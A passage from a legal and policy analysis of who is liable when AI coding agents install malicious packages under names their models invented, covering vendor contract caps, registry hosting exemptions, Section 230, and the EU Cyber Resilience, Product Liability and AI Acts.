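The last reason is serious. The others are weaker for invented packages than for security failures in general, because the mistake began in the developer's model. A developer could offer a narrow indemnity that covers only packages whose names its model invented, up to a fixed sum. It could borrow the conditions from copyright indemnities. OpenAI already withdraws its copyright indemnity from API and enterprise customers who disable or ignore relevant safety features, and it could likewise withdraw a package indemnity from customers who switch off a package check.

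### When the clauses fail

Nearly all of these limits apply only to the extent the law permits, which depends on whether the customer is a consumer and which country's law governs the contract.

#### Consumers in the EU and the UK

Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes inappropriate limits on a consumer's rights when the seller performs badly. Suppose the hobbyist lives in the EU, pays Anthropic €20 a month and loses €1,500 when the package wipes the computer. The cap would limit the claim to €120. If a court finds the cap unfair, it can't raise it to a reasonable figure, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that national courts may not revise unfair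 terms. The cap would no longer apply, and the hobbyist could claim the full €1,500 under national law.

The hobbyist still has to show that the company did something wrong. OpenAI's European terms help, because OpenAI promises consumers reasonable skill and care, sets no cap on its liability, and accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the consumer signed up. Researchers have been publishing on invented package names since 2023, so OpenAI would struggle to call such a loss unforeseeable. EU law also forbids producers from excluding product liability by contract. In the United States, the same hobbyist would face a limit of $100 or a year's payments.

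The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar fairness test. The Act also gives consumers a claim when digital content damages their device and the trader could have prevented this with reasonable care. A vendor would answer that the damage came from the attacker's package, which the vendor never supplied. This answer is less convincing if the vendor's AI agent fetched the package.

#### Businesses under UK and German law

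Businesses also get some protection, though less. Under the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a company that limits its liability for negligence or in its standard terms must show that the limit is reasonable. When the limit is a sum of money, the court considers the company's resources and whether it could have insured itself. In *St Albans v. ICL* (1996), the English courts refused to enforce a software supplier's £100,000 liability cap because the supplier held £50 million of insurance, among other reasons. A customer of a large AI company would cite this case, and the company would cite the many later cases in which judges declined to interfere with commercial contracts.

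German law is stricter. Nobody can exclude liability for their own intentional harm in advance, and standard terms can't exclude or limit liability for gross negligence. The Civil Code sets out the gross negligence rule for consumer contracts, but courts apply much the same rule between businesses. Standard terms also can't exclude liability for breaching a contract's essential duties, even through ordinary carelessness, but they can limit it to typical, foreseeable loss. German courts normally strike out a clause that goes too far instead of trimming it, and adding "to the extent permitted by law" generally doesn't save it. Anthropic's business cap has no exception for gross negligence, so it would probably fail under these rules.

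However, Anthropic's European business contracts fall under Irish law, which is more permissive about liability limits between businesses. Courts usually respect the choice of law in a cross-border contract, so a British or German firm may be unable to use its own country's rules against Anthropic. If the photo firm is German and uses German-law terms with its own customers, Germany's strict rules apply when the business customer sues it for €100,000, but not when it tries to recover the money from a vendor whose contract is under Irish law.

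#### Gross negligence in US states

US states generally let businesses limit liability for ordinary negligence, but many make an exception for gross negligence, meaning reckless indifference to the rights of others. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire-alarm company's dispatcher ignored signals from a burning skyscraper. New York's highest court held that a contract can't exclude liability for gross negligence or limit it to a nominal sum. A $100 cap looks nominal, but a cap of twelve months' fees for a large customer may be too high to count as nominal.

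California law governs much of this market, since Anthropic applies it to business customers outside Europe and OpenAI applies it to individual accounts used for business. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a case about a drowning at a summer camp, the state's Supreme Court held that a release generally can't cover future gross negligence. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), it held that a company can't cap its liability for wilful injury either. California law is less settled on whether a cap in a business contract can apply to gross negligence. OpenAI's business agreement largely avoids the problem by excluding gross negligence from its cap.

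An invented package name is unlikely to amount to gross negligence by itself, because every major model tested so far invents some. The photo firm would have a better case if someone had told the vendor that a particular package was malware and the vendor's agent had kept installing it for weeks.

### Are the disclaimers fair?

Vendors can defend these terms by arguing that they don't know how much is at stake in each project, since the same coding agent may write a hobbyist's game or a hospital's booking system. The customer does know, and can arrange backups and reviews to match. Vendors can also argue that their fees are too low to cover large losses. A subscriber who pays €100 a month would take 250 years to pay €300,000. Anthropic tells individual users outside Europe that it would not offer them the service on these terms without the limits.

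But this comparison exaggerates the cost, because most subscribers will never have such a loss. If one firm in 10,000 lost €300,000 this way each year, full compensation would cost €30 per firm, compared with the €6,000 a year that the photo firm pays. At one in 100, it would cost €3,000, or half that fee. Nobody has published a figure for how often this happens. The vendors are best placed to estimate it, and they could offer a higher cap for a higher price if the risk turned out to be small.

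The vendors' remaining argument is that the user controls what gets installed. The usual reply is that users can't inspect the model, so they don't know how often it invents package names or which requests make it do so, while the developer can measure both. This reply is only partly right, because users can notice that a package is three days old without understanding the model. The vendor's argument is fairly strong when a firm's programmers approve each new package. It is much weaker when the vendor has made automatic approval the default, as Anthropic has on several plans, because the customer then has no natural point at which to do the checks the contract requires.

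## Can a registry be held responsible for what it hosts?

The photo firm can recover little from the tool vendor, so it may turn to the registry that hosted the malicious package. It would probably recover nothing there. The registries' terms leave the risk with whoever downloads a package, and both EU and US law protect services that host other people's material. In the EU, a registry loses this protection if it learns that a package is malware and doesn't remove it quickly. Tool vendors that run their own marketplaces, such as Cursor, have less protection. In October 2026, Cursor distributed a backdoored extension for about eleven hours.

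### What registries promise

Registries ban malware and reserve the right to delete it, but most don't promise to look for it. Under its Open-Source Terms of March 2022, npm "may, but does not promise to, review content". PyPI (2025) gives no assurance that its service is free of viruses, and its users bear the risk of anything they download. The team behind crates.io, the Rust programming language's registry, doesn't search for violations and relies on the community to report them, under a policy in effect since November 2023 (Bieniek, *crates.io Policy Update RFC*, 2023).

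Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) cover AI models, which can also contain malicious code. Users download them at their own risk, although a partner company scans them, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. Cursor goes further with its marketplace plugins by checking the publisher's identity and reviewing the code, but its approval doesn't certify that a plugin is secure.

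| Registry | Operator | Date of terms | Screening promised | What a downloader can claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm | GitHub, part of Microsoft | March 2022 | None | At most $50; no indirect losses |
| PyPI | Python Software Foundation, a non-profit | February 2025 | None | No indirect losses, lost profits or lost data |
| crates.io | Rust Foundation, a non-profit | November 2023 | None | The policy sets no limit |
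| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, a company | September 2022 | None | 12 months' fees, or $50 for free services; no indirect losses |
| Cursor Marketplace | Cursor, a tool vendor | Undated | Review of publisher and code | Depends on Cursor's separate user terms |

Some registries now do more than their terms require. Since July 2026, npm has scanned each new package before anyone can install it, which usually takes about five minutes, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). It then publishes the package, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the change but doubts how much it will catch, because GitHub's existing technology left hundreds of malicious packages online each day.

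### Publishers, agents and people who never saw the terms

Both npm and crates.io forbid packages that exist only to reserve a name. A tool vendor that registered the names its own model invents, to keep attackers from using them, would therefore break the rules. The registries could easily make an exception for this, or reserve the names themselves.

The terms also expose volunteers to liability. npm holds account owners responsible for everything that happens through their account, authorised or not, until they close it or report the problem. Account owners must also reimburse npm if their content breaks the law or npm's rules and someone sues npm over it. Under these terms, a volunteer who falls for a phishing email could owe npm money for the malware that an attacker then publishes. A court might well refuse to enforce this, but the terms don't explicitly protect the volunteer.

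None of these registries forbids AI agents from downloading packages. PyPI requires a human to open each account, but downloading doesn't require an account. crates.io limits programs that use its interface to one request per second and requires them to identify themselves. npm always considers five million requests a month from one company too many. Installing express downloads 68 packages, so a vendor that runs agents on its own servers would reach that limit after about 73,500 installations in a month, unless it kept copies of the packages. Exceeding the limit could get the vendor blocked, but it wouldn't give the photo firm a claim.

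The terms may not bind the photo firm. npm treats anyone who uses the registry as having accepted them, even without an account. But a programmer who types "npm install", or whose agent types it, never sees them. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a US appeals court refused to enforce terms against people who had downloaded free software without having to view or accept them. If a court followed that case, the $50 cap would not apply to many users. The firm would still need a legal ground for its claim, and the hosting laws would block most of the possible grounds.

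### The package's own licence

Open-source licences usually add another disclaimer. The MIT licence, one of the most common, provides the software "as is" and excludes all liability of authors and copyright holders. The Apache 2.0 licence does much the same for contributors, except where the law doesn't allow it, such as for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

These clauses mainly protect the people who wrote the package. They would not protect the attacker in the photo-app case, who caused the harm on purpose. They matter much more to an honest volunteer whose package turns out to have a security flaw.

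### When EU law stops protecting a host

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 exempts hosting services from criminal liability and compensation claims over material they store at a user's request. The exemption applies as long as the service doesn't know the material is illegal and, for compensation claims, isn't aware of facts that make this apparent. Once it knows, it has to remove the material "expeditiously", which the Act doesn't define in hours or days.

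Malware published to break into other people's computers is illegal throughout the EU, but a package that merely has a security flaw is usually legal. Telling npm about the flaw in node-serialize therefore wouldn't end npm's exemption from liability.

A report ends a host's exemption from liability only if it identifies the exact material and lets a diligent host see that the material is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A message that names a package and quotes its password-stealing code should be enough. A list of names that attackers might register isn't enough, because there is nothing to remove yet. Churilov's warnings to the registries about invented names therefore wouldn't have ended their exemption, even if attackers later used every name.

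Suppose the attacker uploads the photo-app package on Monday and a security company reports it on Tuesday. The registry keeps its exemption if the firm's agent installed the package on Monday, but if the package is still available on Thursday and the agent installs it then, the exemption probably no longer covers the firm's loss. The firm would still need a claim under national law, most likely in negligence, and would have to show that quicker removal would have prevented the breach.

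The Act doesn't let governments require hosts to monitor everything they store. A host also doesn't lose its exemption just because it searches for illegal material voluntarily, so npm can scan packages without giving up its protection. But what it finds can count against it, because the EU's Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) that a host can become aware of illegal material through its own investigations. If npm's scanner held back a package and an employee released it despite clear signs of malware, npm would struggle to argue that it didn't know.

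The exemption may be less certain for registries that charge nothing. The Act covers services normally provided for payment, although the payment can be indirect. npm probably qualifies because it supports GitHub's paid business, and PyPI sells accounts to companies. A purely charitable registry might fall outside the Act, in which case it would have neither the Act's duties nor the exemption.

### Section 230 in the United States

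US law protects registries even after a warning. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that this protection continues after someone tells the service about harmful material. If the registry left the photo-app package up from Tuesday to Thursday, it would probably still be immune.

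Courts have applied Section 230 to software. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users had downloaded a fake wallet app from Apple's App Store, and it stole their cryptocurrency. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred claims over Apple's failure to keep the app out, but not claims based on Apple's own statements that the store was safe. Those claims still failed because the users hadn't described the alleged deception in enough detail. A registry that advertises its packages as safe therefore takes a risk that a registry with cautious terms like npm's avoids.

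The facts of *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024) closely resemble a package hijacking. Scammers took over popular YouTube channels to advertise fake bitcoin giveaways. A California appeals court held that Section 230 blocked most of the victims' claims, including the claim that YouTube's poor security had let the scammers in, but it allowed the victims to revise a claim about the verification badges that YouTube itself had displayed on hijacked channels. A registry that marks a publisher as "verified" could face the same argument if an attacker takes over the publisher's account.

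Section 230 gives less protection to companies that sell a product or design one badly. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court let a customer sue Amazon over an exploding laptop battery from an outside seller, because the claim concerned Amazon's role in the sale. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court allowed a claim that Snapchat's own speed filter had encouraged dangerous driving. These cases don't help much against a registry that gives away other people's code, but they could help against a vendor whose editor installs that code automatically.

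### Product liability and the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability for defective software, but not for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under one recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the rules, offering such software on an open repository doesn't count as putting it on the market unless this is part of a commercial activity. A non-profit registry that gives packages away should therefore not be liable under the directive.

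Article 8(4) may also apply to commercial marketplaces that let consumers make contracts with traders. It covers cases where a marketplace presents a product in a way that would lead an average consumer to think it came from the marketplace or someone under its control. If the victim can't identify a company in the EU to sue, they can ask the marketplace to name one or to name its own supplier. The marketplace can be liable if it can't do so within a month. It could therefore be liable when the publisher is an anonymous attacker, but an attacker who gives a package away may not count as a trader, and installing a free package may not count as a contract.

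The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software sold in the EU, applies in full from December 2027. Under one of its recitals, hosting software on an open repository or through a package manager doesn't by itself count as supplying it on the market. The host becomes a distributor only if it supplies the software as part of a commercial activity. A distributor has to check that a product carries the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that it meets EU rules. It also has to stop supplying a product it has reason to believe breaks those rules. Fines for distributors can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

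The Act also creates lighter duties for "open-source software stewards". These are organisations, usually foundations, that give lasting support to particular open-source products meant for commercial use. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report some serious problems. The authorities can order a steward to correct a failure but can't fine it.

The Python Software Foundation is probably a steward of the Python language, which it supports directly. That doesn't make it the steward of every package on PyPI, because hosting a package is different from supporting its development. Steward status exempts an organization from fines but not from claims for compensation, so if the foundation carelessly caused someone a loss, that person could still sue.

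### The backdoored extension in Cursor's marketplace

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions offered a malicious version of the Claude Code extension, an add-on for using Anthropic's coding agent in the editor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it was available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time and affected at most 5,000 users. It sent the attacker details about each computer and tried to open a permanent back door. On most computers the attacker couldn't have logged in, because this required administrator rights the extension didn't have.

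Cursor removed the extension, shut down the marketplace, replaced its security keys and rebuilt the system. It later added a second affected version to its notice, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the copies on Anthropic's own channels were fine. Anthropic's position was therefore much like that of a developer whose package is hijacked, and it is hard to see what the company should have done differently.

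A registry's liability may depend on how the attacker got in. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes an attacker who published a malicious extension to Cursor's marketplace. If the attacker used an ordinary publisher account, Cursor was hosting another person's upload. But Cursor replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace, which suggests that it at least suspected a break-in to its own systems. If there was a break-in, the EU exemption might not apply, because an intruder who replaces a file on a server isn't a user who asked the company to store it. Cursor would have a better argument under Section 230, because the malicious code still came from someone else.

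The victims would also have to prove a loss. Cursor told affected users to remove the malware, replace their passwords and keys, and consider rebuilding their computers. If each of the 5,000 users spent two hours on this at €50 an hour, the total would be €500,000, even if the attacker stole nothing else. For a company, this is mostly pure economic loss, which it would normally have to claim under its contract with Cursor.

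### When the vendor owns the registry

Like Cursor, GitHub has both roles, since it runs npm and sells Copilot, a coding agent. The table compares the position of a non-profit registry with that of a marketplace whose owner sells the coding tool.

| Protection | Non-profit registry | Vendor's marketplace |
|---|---|---|
| EU hosting exemption | Yes, if the Digital Services Act covers the service | For outsiders' uploads only |
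| Section 230 | Yes | For outsiders' code, but not for the vendor's own design or promises |
| Product Liability Directive's recital on open repositories | Yes | Doubtful if the marketplace supports a paid product |
| Freedom from distributor duties under the Cyber Resilience Act | Yes | Doubtful for the same reason |
| Stewards' exemption from fines | For products it supports as a steward | No, for products the vendor sells |

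The vendor's biggest problem is that it does more than host. If its agent searches the marketplace, picks a malicious plugin and installs it on the photo firm's computers, the hosting exemption may still cover storing the plugin, but choosing and installing it are the vendor's own acts. In the eBay case, the Court of Justice held that a marketplace can lose the exemption if it helps sellers promote their offers. An agent that tells a programmer which plugin to use seems to do at least as much to promote it.

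A vendor can also keep control over software after users install it, which a registry can't. npm can delete a package from its servers, but the copies on users' computers remain. Cursor reserves the right to disable marketplace plugins that users have already installed, though it accepts no duty to do so. If Cursor knew a plugin was malicious and left it running for a week, it could hardly argue that it had been unable to act.

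If vendors were liable for their marketplaces, a vendor could close its marketplace and send its agent to a public registry instead. The same malicious code would then reach the same users from a host with less money and probably weaker checks. A rule that attached liability to installing the code, wherever it came from, would avoid this.

### Should registries be the checkpoint?

There is a good case for making registries do more. Every squatted package has to pass through one, whichever model invented the name, so a single block protects the users of every coding tool. A registry can also see when one account uploads fifty suspicious packages in an afternoon, but an individual user can't. Basic checks don't seem prohibitively expensive, since a non-profit runs them. Heise online's *Bugs without bounty* reports that Open VSX, the Eclipse Foundation's extension registry, compares new names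 with existing ones, scans for malware and quarantines suspicious uploads.

But the checks will miss some malware, and a registry that had to pay for every miss could owe very large sums. Suppose attackers get 100 malicious packages a day past a registry's scanner, and one in 1,000 causes a loss like the photo firm's €300,000. The registry would owe about €11 million a year. Microsoft could easily pay that, but the Python Software Foundation, which had 14 staff and a budget of about $5 million in 2025, would be bankrupt within months.

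Stricter screening can delay legitimate software. If a registry received 20,000 new versions a day and its scanner wrongly stopped 1% of them, staff would have 200 legitimate packages to review daily, some containing urgent security fixes. A registry facing unlimited liability would also have good reason to reject anonymous volunteers, who write much of the software that companies rely on. If free registries closed, programmers would probably download code directly from authors' websites, where nobody scans it and nobody can remove it for everyone at once.

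AI companies add to the registries' costs. *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry* (Loungou, 2026) reports that one developer using coding agents can generate as much traffic as dozens of ordinary users. Open VSX now serves more than 300 million downloads a month. The Rust Foundation complains that many large companies use crates.io without contributing to its upkeep.

Some companies have started to pay for registries. Amazon, Google and Cursor were the first customers of a paid Open VSX service, which promises 99.95% availability and gives credits if it falls short. That promise covers only uptime, so it wouldn't compensate a customer for a malicious extension. In January 2026, Anthropic agreed to give the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years, partly for tools to check every PyPI upload automatically. That is roughly four times the photo firm's loss, and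 a trivial sum for a large AI company.

A small charge per download could also cover a lot of liability. With Open VSX's 3.6 billion downloads a year, a charge of less than one cent each could raise €30 million for compensation. Individual programmers wouldn't have to pay if the charge fell only on companies whose products install extensions in bulk. Without this kind of income, it seems reasonable to expect a non-profit registry to run automatic checks and act quickly on reports, but not to insure everyone who downloads from it.

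## Who must check the component under the EU Cyber Resilience Act?

Under EU law, the company that sells the finished software must check its components, so in the photo-app case the duty falls on the photo firm. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, imposes this duty whether a programmer or an AI chose the component. The tool vendor has a similar duty for its own product if customers install it. The model developer often has no duty under this Act, and the EU's separate AI Act adds only a little.

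The European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, after a draft in March. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce it to look to the guidance (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

### Which software the Act covers

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and that a business supplies in the EU. A free product counts if the business makes money from it another way, such as by selling other services through it.

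Whether software counts as a product depends mainly on where it runs. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the July guidance treats an app downloaded to a phone as a product, but not a web application used only through a browser, unless it supports a product. If the photo firm offered its service only as a website, it would have no duties under the Act, although the same malicious package could erase the same photos.

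The photos are on the firm's servers, which the Act covers through its rule on remote data processing. Remote processing is part of a product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed and developed the software or had this done under its responsibility. A storage system that the firm built for its app meets this test. Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which summarises the March draft, adds that a firm's own software can qualify even when it runs on rented servers.

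The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. Using an AI to write the code doesn't change this. Under the guidance, a firm that assembles components into a new product is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought every part. A hobbyist who supplies nothing commercially has no duties under the Act.

### When the duties begin

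Manufacturers have had to report serious security problems since 11 September 2026, including problems in products already on the market. The other duties apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. If the photo-app breach happened in early 2027, the firm would have to report it, but no authority could fine the firm under this Act for failing to check the package.

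An app that the firm first released before 11 December 2027 does not have to meet the security requirements until the firm makes a "substantial modification" to it. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) gives the example of version 1.0.1 of a program, a minor update that keeps the release date of version 1.0.0. A firm could therefore sell an old app with small updates for years without meeting those requirements.

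A new feature can count as a substantial modification if it changes the app's purpose or its security risks in a way the firm hadn't foreseen. Even then, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the firm doesn't have to bring the entire old product into compliance. In the photo-app case, the agent installed the package while adding a feature, so the Act could cover the new package but not most of the app around it.

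### What counts as due diligence

Article 13(5) requires manufacturers to "exercise due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", so that the components don't compromise the product's security. The duty also covers open-source packages that nobody sells. Recital 34 lists four checks, of which a manufacturer should consider one or more, depending on the risk. The table applies these checks to the three kinds of bad package that an AI might recommend.

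| Check | Invented name that an attacker has just registered | Hijacked version of a trusted package | Abandoned package with a known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it carry the CE mark? | No, like most free packages | Usually no | Usually no |
| Does it get regular security updates? | No history, which is a warning sign | Yes, which is misleading | No, which is a warning sign |
| Is it in a database of known flaws? | Probably not yet | Not in the first hours | Yes |
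| Does it pass extra security tests? | Tests may catch the theft of keys | Tests may catch the malware | Tests may show whether the app uses the faulty code |

A manufacturer that only searches the databases will find the abandoned package and miss the other two. The list seems to be based on the assumption that suppliers are honest but sometimes careless. None of the four checks covers who published the package or whether it is the one the programmer needed.

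According to Sorena, the draft guidance also accepts documents from the component's maker, such as technical specifications, as evidence. These offer little protection against slopsquatting, because the attacker can write them. Industry standards may eventually settle which checks are routine. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* gives 31 October 2026 as the deadline for the two core standards, which cover secure development and handling flaws.

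### What the photo firm would need to show

The firm must assess its product's security risks and keep written records. Under the guidance, it can't justify a weak check by pointing to its own budget or its tolerance for risk. The Act doesn't prescribe a form for checking a new package, but for one that runs close to the storage keys, a convincing file would probably contain:

- a source for the package's name other than the model, such as the project's official website
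- the package's age, publisher and release history on the day of installation
- the result of a search for known flaws, with the date
- a test, on an isolated machine, of which files the package reads and which servers it contacts
- the exact version installed, and who or what approved it.

A firm must still make all of these checks when an AI suggests the component. Otherwise, it could avoid the duty by letting an agent make all its choices. The first check becomes much more important, because an AI may suggest a name without a source, whereas a programmer who picks a package from a project's website already has one. A firm that uses a coding agent and leaves this well-known risk out of its assessment would have trouble defending the omission.

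The Act doesn't require a person to do the checking. An agent that looks up a package, tests it and saves the results could produce most of the file. The model's own statement that a package is safe is much weaker evidence, because its training data may predate the package. The firm remains responsible for a poor check, whichever method it uses.

Timing also matters more with an agent, because a package can steal keys as soon as it runs on a programmer's computer, long before the firm releases anything. But the Act protects products, and under recital 11 its rules on remote data processing don't extend to the security of the manufacturer's network as a whole. If the package stole the keys during development and the firm deleted it before release, the firm could argue that it never integrated the package into a product and so never breached Article 13(5). The storage system is part of the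 product, though, so an authority could still ask why one stolen key was enough to erase the photos of 2,000 people.

### The list of components and the duty to fix flaws

From December 2027, manufacturers must keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in their product. It must include at least the top-level dependencies, the packages the product uses directly. For an app built on express, the list could name express and leave out the other 67 packages. The invented package in the photo app would be on the list because the agent installed it directly. In the axios attack, the malware was in a second package that axios pulled in, so the minimum list would show only axios. Authorities can demand the list, but manufacturers don't have to show it to customers.

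Manufacturers must also deal with flaws discovered after release for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. Under Article 13(6), a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever maintains the component and fix the flaw in its own product. If the manufacturer writes a fix for the component, it must share that fix with the maintainer.

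These rules work reasonably well for legitimate packages. Under the guidance, a manufacturer doesn't have to report a flaw if the component no longer has a maintainer, as with node-serialize, but it must still repair or replace the package in its own product.

With an invented package, however, the maintainer is the attacker. A warning would be useful to the registry, which could remove the package, and to the tool vendor and the model developer, whose products may recommend it again. Article 13(6) doesn't require the photo firm to warn any of them.

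### The 24-hour deadline

Two kinds of event trigger a report. One is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning a flaw in the product that attackers are already using. The other is a severe incident affecting the product's security, which includes malicious code running in the product or on its users' systems.

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
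| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |

The photo-app breach looks like a severe incident. The firm would report it through ENISA's online platform, which sends the report to both ENISA and a national response team. The firm would also have to inform the affected users and report the leaked email addresses separately under EU data protection law.

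Both early deadlines run from the moment the firm becomes aware of the problem. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) explains that a firm becomes aware once an initial assessment has established the problem with reasonable certainty. The platform didn't record that moment when it opened in September, so a firm needed its own records to prove it had reported on time.

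When a popular package has a flaw, a manufacturer that uses the package has to report the flaw only if attackers have exploited it in that manufacturer's own product.

Tool vendors may have to report too. Cursor's marketplace distributed the backdoored Claude Code extension on 29 October 2026, about seven weeks after the reporting duty began. If Cursor's editor is a product under the Act and the marketplace is part of it, Cursor probably had to report the incident within 24 hours.

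### How large the fines can be

noze's *Cyber Resilience Act* puts the maximum fine for breaking the security requirements, the due diligence duty or the reporting duty at €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The photo firm's formal maximum is therefore €15 million, far more than enough to bankrupt it. Authorities must take a company's size into account, so its actual fine would be far lower. They also can't fine a small firm for missing the 24-hour deadline, although they can for missing the later ones.

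A tool vendor with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €250 million, far more than its customers could claim under the liability caps in a typical contract. Vendors therefore have a strong interest in whether their tools fall under the Act.

### Is the coding tool itself a regulated product?

The EU Cyber Resilience Act will probably cover many coding tools, because customers install them. Whether it also covers the model behind a tool depends on who developed the model and how customers access it.

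| What the company offers | Is it a product under the Act? | Does the Act cover the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Installed agent or editor that uses the vendor's own model | Yes | Yes, as remote data processing |
| Model that customers use only over the internet | No | No |
| Installed tool that uses another company's model | Yes | Not directly; the tool vendor must assess the model's risks |
| Downloadable model weights | Usually not, if they are free and open source | Only through the product someone builds with them |

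Claude Code, for example, is an installed agent that runs on the user's computer but can't write code without a model that its vendor, Anthropic, developed. The model service therefore seems to meet every part of the test for remote data processing. Giving the agent away wouldn't change this if people needed a paid subscription to use it.

A model that customers use only through a browser is a service. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) confirm that standalone online software isn't a product. Medium-sized and large cloud providers fall under a different EU law, the NIS2 Directive, which concerns the security of their own systems. The directive doesn't obviously require a provider to stop its model from recommending a package that doesn't exist.

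The treatment of an installed tool that uses another company's model is harder to defend. When Cursor's editor calls Claude, Cursor is the manufacturer, but it neither developed Claude nor commissioned it. According to Sorena, the March draft treats such an outside service more like a third-party component, so the manufacturer has to assess its risks and exercise due diligence. On that reading, Claude is part of a regulated product when Anthropic's agent uses it but an outside component when Cursor's editor does. A developer that offers only access to its model, not an installed product, might avoid the Act altogether.

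Due diligence can still put some pressure on that developer, because the tool vendor has to assess the model. The assessment could resemble Spira and colleagues' comparison of Claude models within Cursor. A vendor that ran such a test before choosing a model would have useful evidence of due diligence, and one that didn't would have to explain why. Large vendors can also demand test results in their contracts with developers, but a small vendor may have to accept whatever the developer publishes.

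The Act's treatment of open weights is less certain. The Act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights consists mostly of numbers that other code uses. Even if weights are software, a developer that gives them away under an open-source licence and doesn't monetise them hasn't placed them on the market. According to Orrick, a company that offers both a free and a paid version of open-source software has only a steward's light duties for the free one. Some "open" models have licences that restrict their use. These models don't meet the Act's definition of open source, so their developers can't count on this treatment. In each case, a company that builds the weights into its own product has to do due diligence on them.

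### Is an invented package name a flaw in the tool?

If the coding tool is a product, its vendor must meet the Act's security requirements from December 2027. For example, the product must have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a product that a cyber threat can exploit.

An agent that invents package names and installs them seems to fit this definition. The vendor could argue that the agent works as designed and that the malicious code belongs to someone else. That argument is weaker for an agent than for a chat assistant, because the agent itself runs the install command that lets the attacker in.

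It seems more sensible to ask whether the product as a whole has adequate protection than to treat every invented package name as a vulnerability. Every major model tested so far invents some names, so vendors might otherwise have to withdraw all their agents. A model that invents 4% of its package names could be acceptable in an agent that stops before installing any package less than a week old, but it would be much harder to defend in an agent that installs every package the model suggests. If protection is judged across the whole product, default settings matter a great deal, and a tool that is offline by default, like the cloud version of Codex in its working phase, is easier to defend.

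An independent body probably won't check the tool before it goes on sale, because the Act requires stricter assessment only for listed categories such as browsers and password managers. Coding agents and photo apps aren't listed, so their manufacturers may assess their own products.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act applies directly to companies that develop general-purpose models, including those behind most coding tools. Since 2 August 2025, these developers have had to give documentation to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. It must give them a good understanding of what the model can and can't do. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025.

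The Act's list of information that a model's developer must provide covers matters such as the model's intended tasks, its licence and the technical means of integrating it, but doesn't mention error rates. A tool vendor could argue that a model's tendency to invent package names is a limitation the developer should disclose, but the developer could probably comply by warning that the model sometimes makes mistakes. The developer gives the documentation to the tool vendor, so the photo firm, which only uses the finished tool, has no right to see it.

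Developers of the most powerful models must also test their models, reduce "systemic risks" (large-scale dangers), report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The official code of practice for these developers focuses on threats such as biological weapons and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Invented package names could lead to a very large attack if thousands of agents installed the same package, but an ordinary breach at a ten-person firm wouldn't count as a systemic risk.

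Free open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they are powerful enough to pose systemic risks. The Commission's 2025 proposal to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems makes little difference here, because a general coding assistant isn't normally one. Orrick notes that the Commission may issue guidance on how the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act interact.

### Why victims get no money from the Cyber Resilience Act

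If an authority finds that the photo firm broke the Act, it can order the firm to fix its app, withdraw it from sale or pay a fine. The Act does not give the 2,000 people who lost their photos a right to compensation.

The Act does let approved consumer organisations bring group actions against companies that violate it. A court could order the firm to stop violating the Act, but the organisation would need another legal basis for compensation. Recital 31 points to the EU's product liability rules, under which a violation of the Act may help victims show that the product was defective. The firm can't use the Act to recover its own €300,000 loss from the vendor either.

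### Is the manufacturer the right party to check?

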